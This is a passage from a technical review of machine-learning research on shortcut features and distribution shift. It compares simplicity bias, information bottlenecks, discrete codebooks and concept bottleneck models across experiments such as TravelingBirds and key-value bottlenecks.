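Marty and colleagues measured reliance on each feature by randomizing one feature at a time, as Shah and colleagues did. Across many versions of the task, the dataset size at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the size the theory predicted. Networks made the first switch with less data when the colours were noisier, and needed more data to make the second when the set of patterns was larger. The networks switched gradually and used both features during the transition, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

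The high correlation partly reflects how $L(p)$ was estimated. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, so the estimate comes from training the same kind of network on one informative feature at a time, using larger and larger datasets. The excess prediction loss before performance levels off is added up, and the total is used as the description length. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which feature a network will use when several are present, but not why the network learns colour faster than shape. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers, because the estimate requires retraining from scratch at every dataset size.

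### Compressing the representation, the model or the input

An information bottleneck limits how many bits the representation carries about each input, while a shortest-description learner minimizes the bits needed to describe the function that computes the prediction. In the waterbird photographs, the type of bird and the type of background each take 1 bit to encode, but a function that recognizes waterbirds in any pose is far more complicated than one that recognizes water. If the two features predict the training labels equally well, the bottleneck favors neither, but the shortest-description learner uses the background. Adding a bottleneck to a network with a simplicity bias may therefore leave the shortcut in place.

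More data also affects the two penalties differently. The penalty on the model's description length is spread over all the examples, so with ten times as many it matters a tenth as much per example. A bottleneck penalty applies to each example, so its strength relative to the prediction loss doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. More data can therefore overcome a preference for simple models, but weakening the bottleneck penalty requires lowering $\beta$.

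Another approach is to limit the input. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a small language model to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. A standard chain-of-thought model sees all the work so far, while a recursive model sees only the current subproblem. The standard model can imitate the recursive one with little overhead, so both have similar guarantees in distribution. But suppose some rule that reads the full text fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that reads only the subproblem. The paper proves that this rule must give a different answer to some familiar subproblem when the surrounding text changes.

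In the experiment, both models were at least 99.6% accurate on traces up to the longest length in training, 595 tokens. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the standard one 24.5%. The irrelevant text was hidden from the recursive model, so it could not use that text, however simple or predictive it was. Yang and colleagues prove that the recursive model's answers to subproblems it has learned carry over to any new context, though not to new subproblems. On traces more than five times the training limit, where some subproblems were longer than any in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%.

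This works because the designers knew which text was irrelevant, and markers in the trace show where each subproblem begins and ends. A photograph has no such markers to identify its background as irrelevant. Concept bottlenecks also use human knowledge about what should matter, but they apply it to the representation, so the encoder still receives the whole image and can use the background to predict a concept.

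### From ideal learners to trained networks

The theorems on entropy describe the best solutions of an optimization problem, but they can't show which solution gradient descent reaches in finite time. The theorems on IB-IRM hold only for linear models. None of these theorems can show whether a given photo dataset is more like the two-feature example or the counterexamples, because that depends on how the shortcut behaves outside the training data.

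In the two-feature example, plain gradient descent eventually finds the classifier that ignores the shortcut, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the penalty speeds this up. With 90% agreement and one particular penalty strength, the shortcut's weight falls to 0.1% of the stable feature's weight. After the same amount of time without the penalty, it is still at least 9%.

That proof, like their experiments, replaces entropy with variance, which is easier to optimize. But doubling all the values of a discrete feature leaves its entropy unchanged and quadruples its variance, so a variance penalty depends on how spread out the values are as well as how many there are. Deng and Jia attribute the failed runs of their algorithm to this substitution.

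The optimizer also affects which feature a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard stochastic gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer under which networks learn different features at more even rates. The training images were handwritten digits with an added pixel that served as a shortcut. Gradient descent gave the more robust network when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon gave the more robust network when the pixel was bright. Simplicity bias can therefore protect against a weak shortcut and increase reliance on a strong one.

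What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the nonlinear function applied at each unit of a network. They trained on combined digit-and-photograph images like those of Shah and colleagues. Networks with the standard activation function, ReLU, again used only the digit. Activation functions optimized for either half of the image made the networks rely more on that half. The optimization used validation images in which only the chosen half predicted the label, so the method required knowing which feature to favor. Even with the optimized functions, long training eventually led the networks back to the digits.

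Results for IB-IRM on trained networks are mixed. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares it with several other approximations of IRM by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that uses only stable features should have similar calibration in every environment, and IB-IRM had the most consistent calibration of the methods tested. But Yoshida and Naganuma also note that no approximation of IRM has generally exceeded the out-of-distribution accuracy of well-tuned plain training.

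## Discrete codes: generalization bounds and small controlled tasks

Rounding by itself doesn't favor the stable feature. The main theoretical argument for discrete codes is instead about how many training examples a network needs before its training error reliably predicts its error on new data. Researchers have also tested discrete codes on shifted data, mostly in small artificial tasks where they control exactly what changes.

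### Why a finite code tightens a generalization bound

A generalization bound limits the gap between a model's average error on its training examples and its expected error on new examples from the same distribution. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication in Structured Architectures Enhances Generalization*, proved such bounds for networks whose components exchange messages. One example is the transformer, the design behind most language models, in which each position in a sequence passes information to the others. Each message is a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers. Their method splits $h$ into $G$ segments and replaces each segment with the nearest of $L$ vectors in a shared codebook, so there are at most $L^G$ possible messages.

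Let $\varphi$ be any bounded quantity that later layers compute from the message, such as an error score between 0 and 1. Let $\varphi_k$ equal $\varphi$ when the message is number $k$, and zero otherwise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ independent training examples, the following holds for every message $k$ at once:

$$\Big| \mathbb{E}[\varphi_k(q(h))] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \varphi_k(q(h_i)) \Big| \le \alpha \sqrt{\frac{G\ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

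where $q$ is the rounding step and $\alpha$ is the largest value $\varphi_k$ can take. Without rounding, the bound becomes

$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{m\ln(4\sqrt{nm}) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{\bar\varsigma_k R}{\sqrt n},$$

where $R$ is the maximum length of a message vector and $\bar\varsigma_k$ measures how sharply $\varphi$ changes when the message changes a little.

The proof uses the fact that all inputs that round to message $k$ lead to the same later computation, so $\varphi$ has a single value for all of them. Sampling error then affects only the estimate of how often message $k$ occurs. For one message, the chance that the observed frequency is off by more than $t$ is at most $2\exp(-2nt^2)$. Requiring accuracy for all $L^G$ messages at once adds $\ln L^G = G \ln L$ to the bound. Continuous messages may all differ from one another, so the proof has to group them into up to $(4\sqrt{nm})^m$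 small regions and allow for variation within each region.

With 10,000 examples, $\alpha = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$, 15 segments and 30 codes, the first bound is about 0.05. For continuous messages of 512 numbers, the first term alone is 0.48.

These figures overstate the method's benefit because they bound the contribution of only one message at a time. A separate theorem by Liu and colleagues bounds the total error, with $4L^G \ln 2$ in place of $G \ln L$. With one segment and 30 codes, $L^G$ is 30 and the bound is useful. With 15 segments, $L^G$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$, and no dataset is large enough to bring the bound below the largest possible error. The matching bound for continuous messages is larger still, but this is weak evidence for discrete codes when neither bound is informative. A smaller codebook would tighten the bound but limit what the model can represent. *Task-Driven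 Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) analyses this as a trade-off between the best achievable accuracy and the number of examples required.

All these bounds also assume that the test data come from the training distribution. Suppose a layer has one code for water and one for land, and 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background. A classifier that predicts the type of bird from this code has a training error of 5%, and the bound correctly implies an error close to 5% on new photographs from the same source. If 95% of the test birds appear on the opposite background, the error is 95%. The bound does not apply to this test set because the shift changed how often each code occurs with each label.

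### Fewer objects and longer sequences

Liu and colleagues also hypothesized that a shared codebook would let components reuse familiar messages in new situations. They tested this by changing the task after training.

| Task | Training | Tuning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how objects move on a 5-by-5 grid | 5 objects | 4 objects | 3 and 2 objects |
| Predict the motion of three balls | Radius 3 | Radius 4 | Radius 2 |
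| Add numbers, then wait through filler tokens | 500 fillers | 200 fillers | 1,000 fillers |
| Predict the next scene in Atari games | Start at frame 50 | Start at frame 250 | Start at frame 150 |

The models with and without codes differed only in the rounding step, so this comparison is cleaner than most. Liu and colleagues report that codes improved results on the shifted versions of the grid, ball and adding tasks, and that the improvement on the grid tasks was statistically significant. They show these results in bar charts without printed values. On the adding task, rounding to the nearest code also did better than Gumbel-Softmax, which draws a code at random according to scores that the network computes.

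Discrete codes raised the average score on all eight Atari games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.14 to 0.30 on Pong, from 0.20 to 0.29 on Alien and from 0.05 to 0.08 on Space Invaders. Six of the eight gains are reported as statistically significant, but only five of the listed p-values are below 0.05.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022), gave less consistent results. It compared continuous messages with codes from a fixed codebook on seven Atari games and a grid task. Codes scored higher on five tasks and lower on three, including Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, where codes had scored higher in the 2021 experiments. The follow-up doesn't describe its test data as shifted, so the two sets of scores may measure different things. It also proposed letting the network select among codebooks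 of different sizes for each input. This method beat the fixed codebook on seven of the eight tasks, but on Ms. Pac-Man it scored about 0.06, compared with 0.15 for continuous messages.

The benefit of discrete codes also depends on the codebook's position. In the object-prediction networks, each object receives the sum of the messages from all the others. Liu and colleagues obtained their gains by rounding that sum. Rounding the separate messages before adding them gave significantly worse results, which varied widely between runs.

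Codes also helped on a task with no described shift. On questions about the relation between two objects in an image, a transformer's accuracy rose from 76% to 88% with eight segments. Some of the gains under shift may therefore reflect a better model overall. Liu and colleagues also chose settings on a different version of each shift (see the table's tuning column), which is another reason for caution.

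None of these tasks contains a planted shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in training but not at test. For example, a model trained on five objects and tested on two has to apply the same rules of motion in an emptier grid. The results suggest that discrete codes can help a network handle a familiar kind of message in a new setting, but the experiments didn't measure which features the messages carry.

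### Frozen keys and learnable values

The codes in these networks change throughout training. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, a paper first posted in 2022, split each code in two so that one half could stay fixed. A key determines which inputs share a code, and a value determines what the rest of the network receives. An image passes through the model as follows:

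1. A pretrained encoder, which stays frozen, turns the image into a vector.
2. Fixed random projections turn that vector into $C$ short vectors, one for each of $C$ codebooks.
3. Each codebook finds the key nearest to its short vector and returns the value paired with that key.
4. The model averages the $C$ values and converts the average into class probabilities.

A moving average, computed on unlabelled data, spreads the keys across the region that the encoder's outputs occupy, and then the keys are frozen too. Training with labels changes only the values. The main experiments used 256 codebooks with 4,096 key-value pairs each, and every value had ten numbers, one per class. A training image therefore changes at most 256 of about a million values.

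Träuble and colleagues prove a bound that does allow for a shift. Let $g$ be a random change to the input, such as added noise, that leaves the label alone. With high probability, the expected loss on changed inputs satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x)),y)\big] \le \frac1n\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2e/\delta)}{n}} + B_g(f) + \mathcal{G}(f).$$

The term $B_g(f)$ is the increase in loss that the change causes, averaged over the regions of inputs that share keys. The last term measures the complexity of the model class. It is generally positive for a model without the bottleneck but zero for the key-value model. For the key-value model, $B_g(f)$ is also zero if $g$ never moves an input to a different key. The constant $c$ may grow with the number of codebooks.

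The theorem's protection depends on that condition. As with any rounded code, mild noise may leave the keys, and therefore the prediction, unchanged, although with 256 codebooks all 256 lookups have to stay the same. A switched background satisfies the condition only if the frozen encoder already ignores backgrounds. If the encoder's output depends on the background, a waterbird photographed on land may be matched to keys whose values came mostly from landbirds, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

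### Learning in stages

Träuble and colleagues designed the model for continual learning, in which the training data arrive in stages. Because each update can change all its weights, a standard network tends to lose what it learned in earlier stages, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

The main test used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The key-value model trained on two classes at a time, with 2,000 passes over each pair, without access to earlier images and without being told when a new stage began. It was then tested on all ten classes. With one pretrained encoder it reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 71% for the best earlier method that could work under the same rules. Linear classifiers on the same frozen encoders forgot most of the earlier classes. The key-value model ended at about the same accuracy as when it trained on all ten classes at once.

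Its accuracy depended heavily on the encoder, ranging from 62.5% with a ResNet50 pretrained without labels to 91.3% with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. With 256 or fewer pairs per codebook, training on the classes in stages gave lower accuracy than training on them all at once, probably because more classes had to share keys.

By the end of training, the model has seen labelled examples of every class in the test, and the test photographs resemble them, so a good result here doesn't show that the model generalizes to unseen kinds of data. The test is difficult because of the order in which the examples arrive. A model can pass by preserving everything it learned, including any shortcuts. For example, if the values attached to keys that match water favor waterbirds, later training on cars won't change them.

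*Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* gives a better idea of what happens when the source of the data changes but the labels don't. Diera, Galke and colleagues (2024) attached the bottleneck to BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, and compared it with a linear classifier on frozen BERT and with methods designed for continual learning.

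| What changes between stages | Best key-value model | Frozen BERT, linear classifier | Best continual-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product under review; labels stay positive or negative | 83.9% | 87.4% | 88.7% |
| The pair of news topics to tell apart | 97.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| The kind of task | 69.7% | 71.9% | 72.7% |

The bottleneck did worst, relative to the others, in the first row. Diera and colleagues suggest that the separation that prevents forgetting also keeps the model from sharing what it learns between products. If reviews of cameras and reviews of books reach different keys, the model can't apply what it learns about praise in one to the other. That is a bad sign for OOD generalization, which depends on such transfer. But this test also covers only products the model trained on.

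At test time, the models in the last two rows were given the stage that each example came from. When Diera and colleagues removed that information, the bottleneck had a large advantage. On eight news topics learned one at a time, the model with the bottleneck reached 81.2%, while a method that stores and replays old examples ended at 16.7%.

The best results on topic pairs also depended on setting the keys with unlabelled text from all the stages. Keys based on Wikipedia worked nearly as well, at 96.3%, but keys set stage by stage gave 59.7%, where guessing gives about 50%. The codes need a broad sample of inputs in advance, so they are less suited to data that nobody anticipated.

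### New combinations of familiar factors

Many shortcuts arise because the training data lacks some combinations. If every waterbird in training stands on water, a waterbird on land is a new combination of two familiar things. Handling such cases is called compositional generalization. A code made of several symbols looks well suited to it because the symbols can combine in new ways.

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested this on two image sets with known factors: simple shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, and photographs of objects on a robotic arm. They trained models without labels on a random 10% of the combinations, then froze the learned representations. They fitted linear models on a few hundred labelled images to predict each factor, and tested the models on combinations absent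 from training.

The study compared two kinds of constraint. Emergent-language models have an encoder that writes a message of up to about ten symbols and a decoder that has to reconstruct the image from it. Disentanglement methods keep continuous numbers but push each number to describe a separate factor. One of them, the β-VAE, does this with a penalty weighted by $\beta$ that works much like the compression penalty of an information bottleneck.

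Stronger penalties generally produced higher disentanglement scores and worse predictions on new combinations. In most cases $\beta = 0$ (no penalty) worked best. The emergent-language models did better than the disentanglement methods, particularly with 100 or 500 labels.

However, linear models did poorly on the symbols themselves and well on a later layer, where the decoder had turned the message back into continuous numbers. Longer messages or a larger vocabulary generally helped, so a tighter bottleneck was generally worse within the range tested. A version that fixed the message length and always chose the most likely symbol, which resembles ordinary vector quantization, generalized less well than the original, so discreteness alone does not seem to explain the advantage.

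Two later papers are consistent with this. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reviews work showing that networks can fail on new combinations even when their representations separate the factors well. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that image generators handled new combinations about equally well with discrete and continuous encodings, provided the generator's training objective was continuous.

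A theoretical paper from December 2025 argues that the difficulty lies in constraining encoders at all. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, assume that a smooth function $f$ generates each image from $K$ groups of hidden variables, one for each thing in the scene:

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f^k(z_k) + \sum_{|\alpha| \le n} c_\alpha z^\alpha .$$

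The first sum draws each thing separately, and the second allows limited interactions between them, in the form of polynomials up to degree $n$.

If the animal and background do not interact, the image of a penguin in a desert equals the image of a penguin on ice, plus a camel in a desert, minus a camel on ice, because the camel and the ice cancel out. A decoder, which maps hidden variables to images, can extend to the unseen combination if its design forces this additive form. The designer can impose the form on every combination because the unseen ones are the empty cells in a known grid of animals and backgrounds.

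An encoder runs in the opposite direction, from images to hidden variables, and the structure is hard to impose on it. Real images occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. The inverse of $f$ has a regular structure along that surface but is almost unconstrained off it. Brady and colleagues prove that the first and second derivatives of a valid inverse at a given image can be almost arbitrary if the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of hidden variables. (Twenty hidden variables would require 8,000 pixel values, and a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288.) To constrain the encoder correctly, a designer would have to know the shape of the surface around unseen images. An encoder may still generalize, but that depends on which one training happens to produce.

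Their experiments used photorealistic computer-generated images of 32 kinds of animals on 10 backgrounds. All the models scored about 99.8% on familiar combinations. On new pairings of animal and background, encoders trained from scratch or pretrained on smaller datasets mostly did poorly, and good results generally required very large pretraining sets or added supervision. Every encoder was close to perfect on new pairs of animals that did not overlap in the image.

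Brady and colleagues then used the decoder in two ways. In search, the model adjusts the encoder's first guess until the decoder reproduces the test image. In replay, the decoder generates images of new combinations and the encoder trains on them. Replay produced a large improvement on new backgrounds, and search added to it. Search also helped with new animal textures, where replay didn't apply. Both methods have an advantage over the plain encoders, since replay supplies approximate images of the missing combinations and search uses extra computation on each test image.

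The theory covers smooth, continuous variables, and the experiments didn't include discrete codes. Discrete codes probably have the same problem, because a codebook restricts which outputs an encoder can produce but doesn't determine which one an unfamiliar image will get. The proof also holds only for generators of the form above, and Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes are much simpler than real ones.

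### Whether the codes are legible

A person can spot a shortcut in a code, as in a prototype, only if they can tell what the code represents. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) examined whether codes are interpretable in language models. They inserted codebooks throughout pretrained transformers and continued training. Each codebook replaces a layer's activations with the sum of the $k$ code vectors closest to them in direction.

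Their most controlled test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which can move to ten others. With $k=1$, they found codes that responded to individual states and identified them with 97.1% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. The codes also influenced the model's output. Replacing the active codes in several layers with those for another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to what should follow that other state.

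Codebooks made the models easier to interpret but less accurate. The analysed model made valid moves only 63.7% of the time, against 96.8% without codebooks. With $k=128$, 95.8% of moves were valid, but each layer's state was then a sum of 128 codes. In a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text, codebooks on the attention layers with $k=8$ lowered next-word accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Some of the codes in the larger model matched recognizable topics, and switching them on steered the text towards those topics.

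Codes in other systems have been harder to interpret. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Kenneth Eaton and colleagues found that the codes in a game-playing agent didn't consistently match objects in the game. Some of the difference may be because text is already divided into discrete units, while one patch of an image can contain parts of several objects.

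Neither work tests the codes under a distribution shift. Tamkin and colleagues changed codes inside the network, which shows what a code does on familiar data. A more direct test of the codes' role under a shift would be to remove information from them, for instance by masking low-entropy bits, and then measure accuracy on shifted data.

Papers from 2026 on new quantizers, including those that produce discrete image tokens, report results on datasets absent from training, but they measure reconstruction. If a codebook reconstructs unfamiliar bird photographs well, its codes contain information about both the bird and the background, so a classifier trained on them could use either.

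## Concept bottlenecks trained on data with planted shortcuts

A concept bottleneck must predict attributes that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour. These labels give it more guidance than a codebook gets, because a codebook's codes have no names and training can't direct them towards the bird and away from its background. To test whether this guidance makes a classifier ignore shortcuts, researchers have planted known shortcuts in training data and then broken or reversed them at test time.

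### Birds on switched backgrounds

Koh and colleagues made the TravelingBirds dataset from photographs of 200 bird species. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen type of location. For example, all black-billed cuckoos appeared on forest paths. For the test images, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

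The table compares the error rates with those of models trained and tested on the original photographs.

| Model | Species error, original photographs | Species error, switched backgrounds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, switched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
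| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

After the switch, the bottleneck models had error rates 13 to 15 percentage points lower than the standard network's, but they still misclassified about half the birds. A concept error of 7% means that about 8 of the 112 attributes were wrong for each bird, twice as many as on the original photographs. Some of the increase may come from the pasted images themselves, which could be harder to classify on any background.

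The joint and independent models performed equally well. Of the two, only the joint model could learn to exploit leakage, so leakage can't have hurt performance much here, although the joint model lost the lead it had on the original photographs.

On TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues compared the bottleneck models only with the standard network, so the gain could come from the attribute labels, the bottleneck or both. The comparison lacks an important control, a network that predicts the attributes as a side task but has no bottleneck.

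### Why sharing a concept helps, and when it doesn't

Koh and colleagues say the gain arises because many species share each concept. Black-winged birds appear on many backgrounds in training, so no single background predicts black wings well. A small example with equal numbers of photographs of four species shows how this works.

| Species | Training background | Black wings | Spoon-shaped beak |
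|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Forest | Yes | No |
| Blackbird | Street | Yes | No |
| Gull | Desert | No | No |
| Spoonbill | Kitchen | No | Yes |

A standard network can identify every crow in the training data with the rule "crow if forest". The corresponding rule for the concept, "black wings if forest", misses all the blackbirds and is right only 75% of the time. A rule that uses the wings themselves is right every time, so training favors it.

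The spoon-shaped beak has no such protection. Only one species has it, so a model that predicts this beak whenever the background is a kitchen is right on every training photograph. Predicting this concept is the same task as predicting the species, and a bottleneck that contains it is as likely to rely on the background as a standard network.

For $N$ equally common species with one background each, the correlation between a particular background and a concept that $m$ species share, including the species on that background, is

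$$r = \sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}} .$$

With 200 species, $r$ is 1 for a concept that belongs to one species, 0.71 for two, 0.31 for ten and 0.12 for fifty. Rare concepts are therefore the most vulnerable to the shortcut, and they often distinguish similar species.

Even when many species share an attribute, the backgrounds still predict it perfectly in the training data. Koh and colleagues cleaned up their noisy attribute labels by majority vote, so all birds of a species have the same attribute labels. Since each species also has its own type of background, a network could memorize which fifty types of location go with black wings. Sharing an attribute across species only makes this shortcut rule more complicated, so the protection it offers depends on the network's tendency to learn simpler rules.

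Sharing also fails when the species that share a concept also share a background. If all web-footed species appear on water and all other species appear on land, the rule "webbed feet if water" is always right, however many species have webbed feet. TravelingBirds avoids this problem because it assigns backgrounds at random, but in ordinary bird photographs, web-footed birds tend to be on or near water.

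Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and say they wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

### Coloured backgrounds and blond hair

The benefit was smaller in a second experiment on the same species. In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) replaced the backgrounds with plain colours. Each species had its own random colour, which appeared with 80% probability in training and 30% in the shifted test. They also trained networks to classify photographs of faces as male or female after planting a link between blond hair and women. The shifted test contained more blond men.

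They proposed a model called coop-CBM, which has a second output that predicts the label directly from the layer before the concepts. This output helps to train the shared layers, but the final prediction still uses only the concepts. An optional extra loss clusters the representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COL}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda\, |d_2| .$$

Here $d_1$ measures the cosine similarity between the representations of images with the same value for a concept, and $d_2$ measures it for images with different values. The loss pulls the first kind of pair together and pushes the second kind towards being orthogonal.

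| Model | Birds, training colours | Birds, shifted | Faces, training pattern | Faces, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9% | 27.7% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% | 93.8% | 76.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 81.2% | 30.8% | 93.8% | 76.1% |
| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% | 95.4% | 81.3% |
| coop-CBM with clustering loss | 85.8% | 36.2% | 95.9% | 82.0% |

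All the concept models beat the standard network on the shifted bird set, but the independent and sequential bottlenecks beat it by only 3 points, with margins of error of about 2.5 points. On the shifted face set, those two did no better than the standard network. The clustering loss added less than a point to coop-CBM's accuracy on either shifted set, which is within the margin of error.

Concept models with higher accuracy in distribution generally had higher accuracy under the shift too. Coop-CBM may therefore outperform the other bottlenecks because it is a better model overall, not because it uses different features. Its direct label output would have been a good control, since it shares an encoder with the bottleneck but bypasses the concepts. However, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou report accuracy only for the final output.

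Accuracy on the bird data also fell further than the described shift can explain. If 80% of the images in the first test had the usual colour, the standard network must have classified at least 34.5% of the other images correctly to reach 86.9% overall. At the same accuracies, it would score at least 54% on a test where 30% of the images had the usual colour, about twice the reported 27.7%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the colours that replaced the usual ones.

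Shortcuts can also enter a bottleneck model through its concept labels, which a standard network doesn't use. In a separate test, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added noise to the birds' concept values, with the amount depending on the group of species. The joint bottleneck's score fell from 80.1% on clean concepts to 71.0%, and coop-CBM's fell from 83.6% to 71.9%.

### When every encoder learns the shortcut

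De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the shortcut one of the concepts. Their models predict a handwritten digit's value and colour, and whether it is odd or even. In training all the odd digits were green, but at test all the even ones were.

An ordinary concept bottleneck connects every concept to the label, so it can learn to predict "odd" from "green". The proposed model, C²BM, arranges the concepts in a graph meant to follow cause and effect. An algorithm first proposes links from correlations in the data. A language model with access to background texts then chooses the direction of the uncertain links and removes those it judges to be spurious. Each variable below the top of the graph is a weighted sum of its direct causes,

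$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j ,$$

where another part of the network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ from the image. In the digit test, the algorithm proposed a link between colour and parity, and the language model removed it.

Removing the link did not prevent reliance on the colour shortcut. All the models, including C²BM, relied on it in the shifted test because their encoders had learned it. Colour helped to predict the digit as well as its parity, since every green digit in training was odd, which halved the number of possible digits. At test, an encoder that has learned this may classify a green 8 as a 3, which makes the parity wrong too. Sharing can't protect the digit concept here, because each digit appeared in only one colour during training.

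The models differed only once De Felice and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting the colour had no effect on any model's parity accuracy, but correcting the digit raised C²BM's to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. This means C²BM's last step relied on the digit more than the other models' did.

This result doesn't show that C²BM generalizes without help, because a person supplied the correct digit, which determines its parity. About a tenth of the predictions were still wrong, possibly because the weights in the formula depend on the image, so its colour can change how much a correct digit affects the prediction. Deleting a shortcut concept after training, which researchers have tried on photographs from the MetaShift dataset, also leaves the encoder unchanged.

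### Concept predictors can use evidence from elsewhere in the image

A network trained to predict a concept such as "black tail" may rely on parts of the image other than the tail. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested which parts concept predictors use. They covered parts of an image with black patches and measured how much each concept's predicted probability changed.

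| Images | Covering the concept's own region | Covering another concept's region |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

In the bird photographs, covering the relevant body part changed the prediction barely more than covering an unrelated part did. In one example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same after a patch hid the tail. The predictor could infer the colour from the bird's head and body.

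In the artificial images, the shape in one position carried no information about the shape in another, and covering the relevant shape had a much larger effect. The correlations between concepts in real images are therefore a likely cause of the problem. Raman and colleagues also prove that a predictor can do well without looking at the concept at all. Suppose $s$ other concept values each imply the target concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and each occurs in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images. A predictor that uses only those other concepts can then achieve an error of at most

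$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s .$$

The second term is the chance that none of the $s$ clues is present, if they occur independently. With ten clues that are each 98% reliable and present in 30% of images, the error is at most about 5%. A bird's body parts provide many such clues. Majority-vote labels make this worse, because a photograph that doesn't show the tail still has a label for tail colour, which the predictor can get right only from other evidence.

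More varied training data reduced the problem. As Raman and colleagues trained on more of the available combinations of concepts, predictions varied less between images with the same true concept value. Changing the bottleneck's design helped less. On the bird photographs, two newer designs that represent each concept by a vector were less sensitive to patches overall, but still about equally sensitive to relevant and irrelevant ones.

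Weak dependence on the right region doesn't prove that a network relies on the background. The patches on the bird photographs covered other parts of the bird, and black patches are unlike anything in the network's training images. Inferring tail colour from the body does no harm when only the background changes, but it fails on a new species with an unusual combination of colours.

### Medical concepts learned from other data

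If a shortcut in the training set is correlated with the concepts as well as the label, the concept predictors need other data to learn to distinguish the concepts from the shortcut. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for chest x-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Its method, KnoBo, builds a bottleneck in three stages.

1. **Choosing the concepts.** The language model GPT-4 reads passages retrieved from medical articles and writes yes-or-no questions that an image could answer, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". The questions must not name the disease. Each new question serves as a search query for more passages. KnoBo keeps the 150 concepts that its classifiers recognize most accurately.
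2. **Learning to recognize them.** A second language model reads about 2,000 reports per concept from a separate collection of images and reports, and marks whether each report implies the concept. These answers become the labels for a simple classifier, $g_c(x) = \sigma(x \cdot W_c)$, where $x$ holds the image features from a frozen encoder and $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability. The x-ray reports came from doctors. No equivalent collection existed for skin lesions, so the vision-language model GPT-4V wrote the descriptions.
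3. **Predicting the disease.** A linear layer combines the 150 probabilities. A language model decides in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, and an extra loss pushes the learned weights towards those signs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N N_C} \lVert \tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}} \rVert_1 .$$

$N$ is the number of diagnoses, $N_C$ is the number of concepts, and each entry of $W_{\text{prior}}$ is +1 or −1. If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 1 adds about 0.24 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1, and a weight of −1 adds about 1.76. The linear layer can still learn a weight with the unexpected sign if the training data support it strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

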